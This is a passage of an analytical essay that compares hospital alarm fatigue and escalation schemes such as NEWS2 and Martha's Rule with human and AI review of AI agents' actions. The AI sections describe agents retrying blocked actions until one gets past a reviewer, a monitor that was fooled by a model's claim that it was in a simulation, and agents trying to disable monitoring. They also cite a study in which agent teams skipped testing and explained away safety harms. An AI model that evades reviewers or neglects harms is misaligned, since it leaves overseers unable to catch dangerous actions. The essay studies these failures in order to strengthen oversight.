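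In three Swedish emergency departments, a high volume of alarms mostly slowed the response to less severe ones. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe alarms after 132 seconds. With 100 more alarms per hour, the median rose by less than a second for severe alarms and by about 21 seconds for less severe ones. The equipment may explain some of this difference, because less severe alarms stop on their own if the patient's readings recover. Confirming an alarm also doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient.

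*Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms*, from a Kenyan hospital, states as a rule that people match their response rate to how reliable they think an alarm system is, so if they think it is 10% reliable, they respond to about 10% of its alarms. This makes sense only if they have other clues about which alarms are real. Without such clues, a nurse who answered a random 10% of alarms would miss nine out of ten real emergencies, and would do better to answer every alarm if missing an emergency is bad enough.

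The quick responses to actionable alarms suggest that the Philadelphia nurses had such clues. But there were only 50 of these alarms, and the definition of "actionable" may make the nurses look slightly better than they were. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. A nurse who arrives quickly is more likely to find something to treat, and a problem that passes before anyone comes may never count.

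Good judgment can also fail when a real emergency looks like the usual false alarm. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) quotes a nurse who says that if the same alarm keeps sounding for a patient who has been there for days, "I would just press the button to silence it." Another nurse describes a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm. In a case like this, it is hard to tell whether whoever silenced the alarm was worn out or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

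The two explanations call for somewhat different remedies. If the number of alarms wears people down, removing any of them should help. If people respond to the odds that an alarm is real, removing alarms helps only when it raises the share that are real. If a hospital halved both its real and its false alarms, nurses would have as much reason to ignore the rest as before.

### What hospitals have tried

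One remedy is to fit the alarm limits to the patient. Drew and colleagues describe a patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat whose pulse averaged 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms per hour for six days. Raising the pulse limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message would have removed most of them.

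Results from whole units are mixed. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews nine studies. In one, staff on a children's unit adjusted the limits for heart and breathing rate by about 15%, and nonactionable alarms fell by up to 43%. In another, total alarms rose after staff tailored the limits. That increase may have been appropriate, because some patients need tighter limits than the default.

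A second remedy is to delay the alarm so that brief disturbances can pass. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of stored data in which lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds would have removed 70% of alarms, although nobody tested how the delay would affect patients. In their own data, waiting ten seconds before sounding the ventricular tachycardia alarm would have removed 85% of the true alarms. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed 93%, but the 12 remaining episodes were all cardiac arrests, and staff would have heard about each one half a minute late.

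Hospitals can also drop alarms that never lead to treatment. Monitors have alarms for extra heartbeats because doctors in the late 1960s thought these beats led to lethal rhythms and treated them with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo, so doctors stopped this treatment, but the alarms remained. Drew's month of data includes 854,901 of them, though the hospital had already silenced them. After the study, it also silenced the alarm for a slower rhythm that needs no treatment. Drew and colleagues expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total.

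Better use of the signals a monitor already collects might achieve more. Drew and colleagues checked a set of false alarms for a stopped heart and found that in 91% of them, a heartbeat was plainly visible in at least one of the seven available leads. The monitor's software hadn't used all seven.

Training can help too, though the studies are weak. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9% after nurses attended workshops. But true alarms also nearly doubled, from about 141 to 262, which training should not cause. The patients may have been sicker in the second period. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports a significant drop in the alarm rate after new settings and a training session, but concludes that these measures are not enough to make alarms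 safe.

In a recent review, Ferreira and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which alarm-reduction programs had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms, and they note that few studies measured what happened to patients. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found no good evidence that combining several measures works better than using one. They also describe a noise-reduction program whose benefits had partly faded by the later follow-up.

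Researchers disagree about whether fewer alarms mean less fatigue. Chromik (2022) found "strong evidence" that software can relieve alarm fatigue. But Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), including Chromik, write in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* that nobody knows whether cutting nonactionable alarms reduces fatigue or improves responses. The more cautious view seems right, because most studies counted alarms and did not time the response to real emergencies. The question is also harder to settle because researchers have no agreed definition of alarm fatigue, as *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025) points out.

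### People who approve AI agents' actions

Coding agents can interrupt their users nearly as often as a monitor interrupts a nurse. Anthropic designed Claude Code to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

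A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of all requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. To find out whether people are paying attention, someone has to include dangerous requests and count how many users approve.

The blog Hyrax reports such a test in its account of Anthropic's announcement. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on.

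This measures alarm fatigue more directly than either video study, because the testers had a known number of dangerous commands to catch. The decline is large, but it explains only a small share of the misses. If the testers had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have caught about 180 commands instead of 143, and would still have missed more than 870.

It is unclear why the testers did so badly from the start. A single command can be hard to judge without knowing what the agent is trying to do, and testers have less to lose than people working on their own files. But dangerous commands were probably more common in the test than in ordinary work. If people pay less attention when such commands are rarer, they may be even less watchful in real use.

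Users seem to think more carefully about a few substantial decisions than about a long series of small ones. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they want something different, so the higher rate does not show that they notice danger.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to favor fewer requests. It says business customers who use auto mode, in which an AI model makes these decisions, complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose to use auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway. An independent repeat of the test with dangerous commands would be valuable, especially if it also counted how many harmless commands people and the classifier blocked.

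There is less evidence about people who review alerts after an agent has acted. OpenAI has published how many alerts its internal monitor raises, but not how often the reviewers misjudge them. Neither company appears to have published how long people spend on each request or alert. The claim that these reviewers will tire is therefore mostly inferred from hospitals and from security operations centers, where analysts watch for attacks on a company's computers.

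The evidence from security centers is also thin. Okta, which sells access-control software, says that security teams face 3,181 alerts a day and leave 40% uninvestigated, though the teams may have sensibly ranked some of those last. Okta argues that people who authorize AI agents' actions will face the same overload, but it bases this on assumed figures. If agents perform 5,000 operations a minute and 5 in 10,000 need a person's approval, that person would receive 2.5 requests a minute, too many to review carefully for long.

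The hospital studies also concern a different task. Nurses can save effort by ignoring a doubtful alarm, because answering it means walking to a room. A programmer has to click whether approving or denying a permission request, and approving it lets the work continue. A paid reviewer of alerts doesn't have that incentive to approve, and might do much better than the testers who blocked 13.6%.

One way to reduce the number of requests is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its tools can't do damage. This resembles removing an alarm that never needs a response. Anthropic calls the approach safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and some tasks need internet access.

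### AI models as reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI now use AI models to make many of these decisions. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude decides whether an action may go ahead, and other safeguards check actions before they run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar system called Auto-review.

Boredom doesn't affect an AI reviewer, and the 89% in Anthropic's test is far better than people's results. But a model's mistakes are likely to follow a pattern. A classifier that wrongly treats one type of dangerous command as safe will probably miss it every time, whereas a distracted person might miss a command once and catch it the next time.

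The agent may also share the misunderstanding, as in the break-in where one of Anthropic's monitors accepted the model's false claim that it was in a simulation. A model from another company might help, though models trained on similar text could still make similar mistakes. A developer could test this by giving several reviewers the same set of harmful actions and counting how many of the actions get past all of them.

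Another problem is that an agent may keep trying after it is blocked. Suppose a reviewer catches 89% of dangerous actions, and the agent tries a different one each time it is blocked. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that a dangerous action gets through is about 30% within three attempts and 69% within ten. OpenAI therefore stops a Codex run automatically after repeated denials, which should make it harder for the agent to find a way around the reviewer.

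It is hard to test an AI reviewer by comparing it with people who approve almost everything. To check that Auto-review would not needlessly block work, OpenAI used internal Codex runs from March 2026 to measure how often it accepted requests that employees had approved. This is a reasonable test of convenience, but it can't establish that the approvals were right. OpenAI tested safety with both existing and synthetic tests, because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous cases. Those results will hold in real use only if the synthetic cases resemble real dangers.

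Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. These requests deserve more attention than routine ones because they follow repeated blocks. But if those blocks were mistakes, the user has learned to expect another. Users who rarely see a request may also have lost the habit of checking, much as ward staff may come to rely on an automated monitor.

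A company can test its human reviewers by occasionally inserting cases it knows are dangerous and recording how many they catch at different points in a shift. Detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, like the one in Anthropic's test, would take about 100 such cases at each point, according to the formula used earlier for rates of bad answers. The company should spread these cases thinly among the ordinary alerts. If reviewers see apparent danger every hour, they will probably pay more attention than usual, and the test will overstate how much they catch.

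## Who responds and what they may do

A reviewer who spots a dangerous case also needs to know what to do next and have permission to do it. On British wards, NEWS2 sets out most of this in advance. The table combines the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) with the time limits the College added in its *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020).

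| Score | Next observations | Who must know | Who responds, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Within 12 hours | Nobody | Nobody |
| 1–4 | Within 4–6 hours | A registered nurse | The nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 on a single sign | Within an hour | The patient's medical team | The team reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | Within an hour | The medical team, immediately | A clinician competent in acute illness, within 60 minutes |
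| 7 or more | Every 30 minutes at first, or continuously | A senior doctor on the medical team, immediately | A team with critical care skills, within 30 minutes |

The time limits apply when a score is new for the patient. Doctors can set different triggers for an individual, such as someone with chronic lung failure, so that the ward doesn't keep calling about readings that are normal for that person. If staff have the equipment but can't get a reading, that requires an immediate response. After a score of 7 or more, a senior clinician should review the patient within an hour if there is no improvement. Whoever responds records when the call came, when they arrived, and the score at which they should be called back.

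These intervals rest mostly on expert judgment. NICE's national guidance, *Acutely ill adults in hospital*, also links observations to graded responses, and a lack of evidence made it hard to write.

### Alerts that require no action

An accurate score may change little if no one is required to act on it. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomized trial by Bailey and colleagues (2013) covering 19,116 patients at one US hospital. Software sent the nurse manager real-time alerts about some of the high-risk patients. The alerts were good at identifying patients who would go to intensive care or die, but patients whose alerts reached the manager did no better than those whose alerts did not. One likely reason is that telling a manager about a risk does not ensure that a doctor sees the patient. Another is that the ward staff may already have known which patients were sickest.

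Nurses' own warnings can also go unanswered. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four units of a US hospital to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4. When a rating rose to 4 during a shift, nurses called a doctor or other senior clinician in 98% of cases, but that person came to the bedside in only 43%. The rating had no official standing, and nobody had formally explained it to the doctors. The rapid response team probably saw some of these patients instead, since it was called within a day after 63% of these ratings.

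Someone also needs to check whether the team's visit worked. In *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system*, Sørensen and Petersen (2015) followed up 253 team calls at a Copenhagen hospital. A day later, 58 of the patients (23%) were still on the ward with a score of at least 7 that neither chronic illness nor a new problem explained. Sørensen and Petersen speculate that staff may have felt they couldn't call the team again because they had already tried that.

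### Calling on worry alone

Nurses can call the team early if they are allowed to call on worry alone. They often describe feeling worried before vital signs change, according to the review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. Most of the evidence is retrospective, though, and people probably remember worries that came true better than those that didn't.

Romero-Brufau's group avoided that problem by collecting the ratings during the shifts. Reviewers who did not know the ratings confirmed 77% of the 492 possible deteriorations that nurses identified. The share was 79% for nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% for newer ones. For predicting a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with the 0.857 that Smith and colleagues reported for NEWS at another hospital. This comparison somewhat overstates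 the nurses' accuracy, because a worried nurse calls the doctor, who may then order the transfer.

The absolute risk of needing intensive care was still low, at 2.6% per day for patients rated 3 or 4, compared with 0.15% for patients in general. So most of the patients the nurses flagged needed a doctor to look at them, but very few needed intensive care. A trigger based on worry should therefore lead to a prompt assessment before any drastic step.

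At a hospital in São Paulo, nurses' worry alone prompted 27% of 4,634 calls to the rapid response team. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* reports that 40% of the patients in these worry-only calls went to intensive care, compared with 50% after calls for abnormal vital signs alone. The study suggests that worried nurses get help early enough to prevent some transfers, but their patients may have been less ill. Either way, the calls were not trivial, since so many of the patients went to intensive care.

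### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills died in an English hospital after her family had repeatedly raised concerns about her condition. Martha's Rule, which hospitals began reporting on in September 2024, has three parts. Staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Any staff member can ask a different team to review a patient if the usual team isn't responding. Patients and their families can do the same. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the results for the first 19 months.

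| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer to intensive care or other specialist care, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. Together, these made up 19% of all calls. Of the remaining calls, 3,340 were also useful because they raised other clinical problems, such as delayed tests or medication.

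From June 2025, hospitals also recorded the patient's last early warning score before the call. In 81% of the deterioration calls with such a score, the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 69% of those calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. The 81% is not the share of deteriorating patients that scores miss, because a patient with a high score should already have had a review, which gives the family less reason to call. There is also no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these patients would have received the same treatment without the call.

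The government extended the scheme to all maternity services in June 2026, and the NHS plans to bring it to every emergency department by March 2028.

### What easier calls cost

So far, Martha's Rule has not overwhelmed hospitals with calls. In March 2026, 216 sites reported 1,180 calls, an average of between five and six each. But some sites may have problems that the average doesn't show. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a helpline that took five to ten calls a month for years and now receives more calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse wants separate routes for those calls. A national evaluation by the NIHR, England's public health research funder, will study the scheme's workload and unintended consequences.

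Adding triggers for milder abnormalities can create far more work than letting staff call for help. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* (Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues, 2015) examined an Australian hospital where a senior nurse had to respond to mildly abnormal readings, the patient's own team to worse ones, and an emergency team to the worst. During their stays, 206 patients set off 3,440 triggers, about 17 each, and two-thirds were in the lowest tier.

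The chart allowed staff to override triggers, and they formally overrode 31% of them. Of the rest, 72% led to no recorded call (78% in the lowest tier and 40% in the highest). Some overrides were surely sensible, because a third of the patients had a do-not-resuscitate order at some point in their stay. But so many ignored triggers may add to alarm fatigue.

Strict rules can also discourage staff from using their judgment. For *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 Danish nurses in groups. The nurses valued the score as a common language with doctors and as a help to inexperienced colleagues. But some found it pointless to call a doctor only because the protocol required it, and doctors sometimes took nurses' worries less seriously when the patient's score was low. Some of the hospitals used a version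 that let nurses adjust the score by −4 to +6 points, but nurses there still felt that adjusting it broke the rules, and they feared making mistakes.

### A ladder of responses for deployed models

An AI company could build a similar ladder with five steps. The times below are rough estimates, except the time for restoring GPT-4o's earlier version, which took OpenAI about a day.

| Step | Who could order it | Time to take effect | Cost to users |
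|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | The reviewer on duty | Minutes | Less privacy, because people read more sessions |
| Run wider tests | The reviewer on duty | Hours to days | None directly, but any harm continues |
| Limit a feature | An on-call safety lead | Minutes to hours | Some tasks stop working |
| Restore an earlier version | The safety lead, with a senior review within a day | Hours to a day | Improvements disappear and answers change again |
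| Suspend the model | The safety lead in an emergency, executives for longer | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses the service |

The first step suits a weak signal, such as a CUSUM alarm with no obvious cause. The reviewer might double the number of sessions people read, or probe the model twice a day. The team should keep its original sample separate so the trend stays comparable.

For the wider tests, the team would run the current version and the original release side by side on new questions, with reasoning on and off where possible. These tests need a deadline. Without one, a team that believes it has the problem under control can keep testing for weeks while users bear the risk, much as ward staff can delay a call for help.

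Limiting a feature makes sense when the problem is confined to one part of the system. The company could turn off stored memories, for example, or require approval before an agent deletes anything. Businesses that build on the model can often do this without waiting for the developer. Limiting a feature is quick only if someone has already built the controls for it.

Restoring an earlier version makes sense when a fault began with an update. Suspension is for severe harm that no smaller step would stop, and it can be limited to one agent. Stopping one agent in the middle of a task delays one user, while shutting down a whole model could disrupt a hospital or business that has no substitute. Such customers need a fallback plan before an emergency.

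A serious event should skip the lower steps, just as a patient whose score jumps from 0 to 7 gets the emergency team immediately. If an agent has tried to disable its monitoring, the reviewer on duty should be able to stop that agent without asking anyone.

People also need authority to act before they are certain. Suppose $p$ is the chance that a suspected fault is real, $H$ is the harm it would do in a day, and $C$ is what users lose in a day without the update. Restoring the old version for a day while the team investigates is worthwhile if

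$$p\,H > C$$

If there is a 20% chance that the fault is real, the company should go back to the old version without waiting for proof whenever a day of the fault would do more than five times as much harm as a day without the update. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers did not have the power to order a return to the old version.

### Why rollback is easier than treatment, and why it is harder

A developer who has kept an earlier version of a model can restore it without first understanding the fault, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to an earlier condition. The developer can also test the old version on copies of real tasks, or give it to a small share of users and compare the results. If the rollback was a mistake, the developer can usually reverse it.

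But restoring the model's weights may not be enough. Anthropic had not changed the underlying model during Claude Code's decline, so restoring an earlier model would have fixed nothing. A developer has to save the system prompt, tools and settings together with the weights. Undoing several overlapping changes at once is quick, but it also removes the good ones and doesn't show which one caused the trouble. Three changes can combine in eight ways and ten changes in 1,024, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

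Users also come to depend on the new version. A business may have rewritten its instructions to suit that version, and suddenly restoring the old one could break work that was going well. The old version may lack recent security fixes. A business that rents a model can't restore a version that the provider has withdrawn.

Rollback does not undo harm that has already happened. Deleted records stay deleted, and someone who made an impulsive decision after a chatbot flattered them still faces the consequences. Memories that the faulty version saved may still affect the restored one. A developer should find and warn the affected users, review what the faulty version stored, and repeat the original measurements a day later to check that the problem has gone.

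### Turning concern into a formal trigger

Martha's Rule and the worry ratings suggest how a company could take people's unease seriously without letting every complaint stop a launch. A concern should guarantee a review within a fixed time by someone outside the team responsible for the product, but it should not guarantee a rollback.

Staff and users need separate routes for raising concerns, because the two groups' concerns are not justified equally often. For staff, the company could ask every tester to rate how worrying the model's behavior seems after each update, from 0 to 4, even for updates that seem fine. After a year or two, the company would know how often high ratings preceded real faults, which OpenAI's account of GPT-4o does not report.

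Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and a tester feels uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 10% of the others. Then 30% of that tester's warnings are correct, about the same as for family calls under Martha's Rule. This is enough to justify a day of extra tests. If two testers judge independently, 77% of the warnings they share are correct, which could justify delaying the launch. Testers should therefore submit their ratings before they discuss the update.

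A company with millions of users can't investigate every complaint in depth. It can first separate reports about conduct, such as flattery or unauthorized actions, from those about price, speed or quality. A specific report of serious harm should go straight to a person. For the rest, an unusual rise can trigger an investigation. If a company normally receives 20 complaints of one type a week and the reports are independent, 34 or more in a week is at least three standard deviations above average. Someone would still have to check whether an organized campaign or a news story caused the rise.

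Users are unlikely to complain about misbehavior they enjoy, so an AI company should also ask them how the model behaved. Under Martha's Rule, the daily question about how patients feel prompted 448 of the deterioration calls, and 80% of those led to a transfer or a change in treatment. The company could ask a random sample of users whether the model did anything they had not requested, or whether it agreed with them when it should have objected. The answers would be imperfect, but some would come from users who would not have complained.

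Some staff concern can be detected from how people work, without asking them. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* describes a hospital system called CONCERN, which looks for signs of nurses' worry in their record-keeping, such as the comments they add to charts. A company could similarly count how often its staff reopen a transcript or send it to a colleague, although this would work only until staff knew about it and changed their habits.

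### AI teams and the effect of a safety lead

Companies increasingly give teams of AI agents work that may include checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams can neglect safety problems that a single agent would have dealt with. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how far to favor safety.

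One condition used a single agent, and the other used a manager agent that divided the work among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

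Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to test the finished software, so they found fewer problems. When they did find one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help when others are present. The single agent's advantage on the sepsis task averaged 24 points across models, but fell to 4 after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it.

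That adjustment may overstate the effect because the AI model that labeled these behaviors had access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence for each label. On the news task, the same behaviors explained part of the gap for only one model.

Several remedies did not reliably work on the sepsis task, including having agents review each other's code, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety, and telling agents to report concerns to the manager. Naming one agent as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the software, increased the sepsis detection rate by an average of 26 percentage points. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety document for the whole team. Without the document, naming a lead worked unevenly on two of the five models.

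The experiments used only Claude models, on tasks designed to make safety and business goals conflict, and they don't show how human reviewers would behave. Still, they give good reason to put one named person or agent in charge of each alert. Whoever is in charge also needs permission to fix the problem, because the agents who could only pass their concerns to a manager did not reliably do better.

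### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some monitoring and reporting, mainly for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Article 72 requires the provider to have a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life. It does not specify a score, a threshold or a testing interval.

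Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

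Articles 72 and 73 were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Both articles depend on that definition, so in practice their duties should begin on those later dates.

A general chatbot or coding agent is often not high-risk in this sense. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Gradual drift that has not yet hurt anyone would usually fall outside both reporting duties, so a company that waits until the law requires a report will act too late to prevent the harm.

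Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that keeps an exact copy of the faulty version, with its settings and logs, can restore the previous version immediately and still preserve the evidence.

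## Whether early warning improves outcomes

A fast response to an alert is worth having only if the patient or user then does better. Torvik and colleagues argue that a score can improve outcomes only if it adds to what staff can already see and they can act on it. An accurate score can fail either condition. For example, predicting a collapse doesn't prevent it if the doctors have no effective treatment left to give.

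### The evidence for NEWS

Most research on NEWS concerns how well it predicts. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) screened 2,814 records for studies that compared patients' outcomes with and without the score, and found 20, eight of which were conference abstracts. Seventeen compared outcomes before and after the score's introduction, with no control group. Two compared groups without randomizing, and only one was a randomized trial.

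Eleven studies gave enough data on deaths to combine. The odds of dying were 21% lower with NEWS (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.94), or about 11 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Scott and colleagues rated the certainty of this result as low. Of the 18 studies that reported relevant outcomes, 12 had a serious or high risk of bias, five a moderate risk and one a low risk. The most common problem was not accounting for other differences between the two periods. Many studies compared different times of year, such as January to June with July to December, so a bad winter could have affected only one of the periods.

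The apparent benefit came entirely from the before-and-after studies. When Scott and colleagues left out results that had appeared only in conference abstracts, the odds ratio rose to 0.91, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.07, which includes 1 (no effect). The largest study covered 13 million UK patients and found an odds ratio of almost exactly 1. But it compared hospitals using NEWS with hospitals using other warning scores, so it provides little evidence on whether using a score is better than using none.

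Results for other outcomes were similarly weak. Intensive care admissions may have fallen (odds ratio 0.63, interval 0.36 to 1.09). Cardiac arrests fell in three of seven studies, and hospital stays shortened in two of four. No study reported that NEWS harmed patients, and Scott and colleagues support its continued use. Better evidence may take a long time to gather, because so many hospitals already use the score that few remain for a randomized comparison.

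In *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) explain that other events during a before-and-after study can change the outcome. They planned a stepped-wedge study instead, in which wards or hospitals adopt a system one group at a time and those still waiting serve as controls.

### Trials that found no clear benefit

MERIT, the 2005 Australian trial of response teams, shows how misleading a study without controls could have been. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, explain that researchers randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as before. Staff at the first 12 spent four months learning when to call the team. The researchers then counted cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions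 and unexpected deaths for six months.

Hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in hospitals without them. The combined rate of serious events was 5.31 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.86 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over the same months, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell significantly across the two groups combined. If the researchers had studied only the hospitals with the new teams, they would probably have credited the teams with an improvement that was happening anyway.

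MERIT does not show that response teams are useless. Its designers expected 18 hospitals to be enough to detect a 30% reduction, but serious events were rarer than expected and hospitals differed more from one another. They later estimated that the trial needed over 100 hospitals. The trial also mostly tested a system that staff were not using, since they called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

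The one randomized trial in Scott's review, by Haegdorens and colleagues (2018), covered 69,656 patients in Belgium. Nurses had four hours of training in NEWS and in a standard way of reporting concerns to doctors. Deaths did not differ between the groups, and the result for unplanned intensive care admissions tended to favor usual care.

In the United States, Bedoya and colleagues (2019) studied 85,322 patients before and after two hospitals began alerting the patient's nurse whenever NEWS reached 7. The rate of intensive care transfer or death was 6% lower at one hospital and 10% lower at the other, but neither change was statistically significant. The software sent 175,357 alerts. At the larger hospital, only 2.2% of alerts came in the 12 hours before a transfer or death, and nurses generally ignored the alerts.

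Sending alerts directly to the response team did not clearly help either. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* covered 571 patients at one US hospital. Software flagged patients in both groups, but the team received alerts for only one group. In that group, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% in the other. Deaths did not differ, though hospital stays were shorter in the group with alerts. With so few patients, the trial could reliably have detected only a drop in transfers of about nine percentage points or more, roughly half.

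### Two systems with lower mortality

Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, got a more encouraging result in Northern California. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a program that 19 Kaiser hospitals adopted at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. Every hour, software used laboratory results, vital signs and other records to estimate each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing unplanned intensive care in the next 12 hours. It raised an alert when the estimated risk reached 8%, which produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

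These alerts went to specially trained nurses working remotely, and ward staff did not see them. The remote nurses read the patient's record, then called a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and contacted the doctor. The response nurses had no regular patients. The remote nurses followed each case to check that staff completed the agreed steps.

Among patients who reached the alert threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days at hospitals where the program was running, compared with 20.4% at hospitals where it was not yet running. After adjustment for severity of illness and other differences, the risk was 16% lower with the program (relative risk 0.84, interval 0.78 to 0.90). If the program caused this, it prevented about one death for every 26 patients who set off an alert. Mortality was lower even though the software caught only 49% of deteriorations, whereas the accurate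 alerts in Bailey's 2013 trial, which went to a nurse manager, made no difference.

The hospitals did not adopt the program in a fully random order, and three-quarters of the patients with live alerts came from the first six hospitals. Escobar's group also found no clear change in treatment that would explain the lower mortality, and could not rule out a general improvement in the hospitals' culture. If care had improved for everyone, mortality should also have fallen among patients who never reached the alert threshold, but it hardly changed (relative risk 0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02). This makes the program a more likely cause, although a better culture might also help the sickest patients most.

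The second system is CONCERN, which infers nurses' worry from how they keep records. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 37 hospital units to display its score and 37 to usual care, and analyzed 60,893 hospital stays. Staff on the units that displayed the score saw a green, yellow or red icon in their patient list. No alarm interrupted them, and the rules for calling for help stayed the same.

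The risk of death was 35.6% lower on units with the score (hazard ratio 0.644, interval 0.532 to 0.778), and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. Rossetti and colleagues also report that stays were 11.2% shorter, but the averages they give, 157.9 hours with the score and 172.7 without it, differ by only 8.6%. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more common on units with the score.

The extra transfers may be how the score saved lives, if staff moved patients in time. They also complicate the count of deaths. The analysis recorded only the first serious event in each stay, so a patient who went to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Judging by the adjusted ratios, units with the score had about 100 fewer deaths than expected and about 100 more transfers. If many of the extra transfer patients later died, the true reduction in deaths was smaller than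 35.6%. Comparing all hospital deaths would show whether it was.

Transfers are a poor measure of success. They rose with CONCERN and fell by 9% at Kaiser, yet both studies found fewer deaths. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a study by Evans and colleagues (2015) in which one ward had more transfers and fewer deaths after introducing automated alerts, while a second ward saw no change. An AI company should be equally careful about counting rollbacks, because an increase could mean that its models are getting worse or that its staff are correcting faults sooner.

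### What the successful systems had in common

The table compares who saw each warning first.

| Study | Design | Who saw the warning first | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT | 23 hospitals, randomized | Ward staff, using written criteria | No clear difference |
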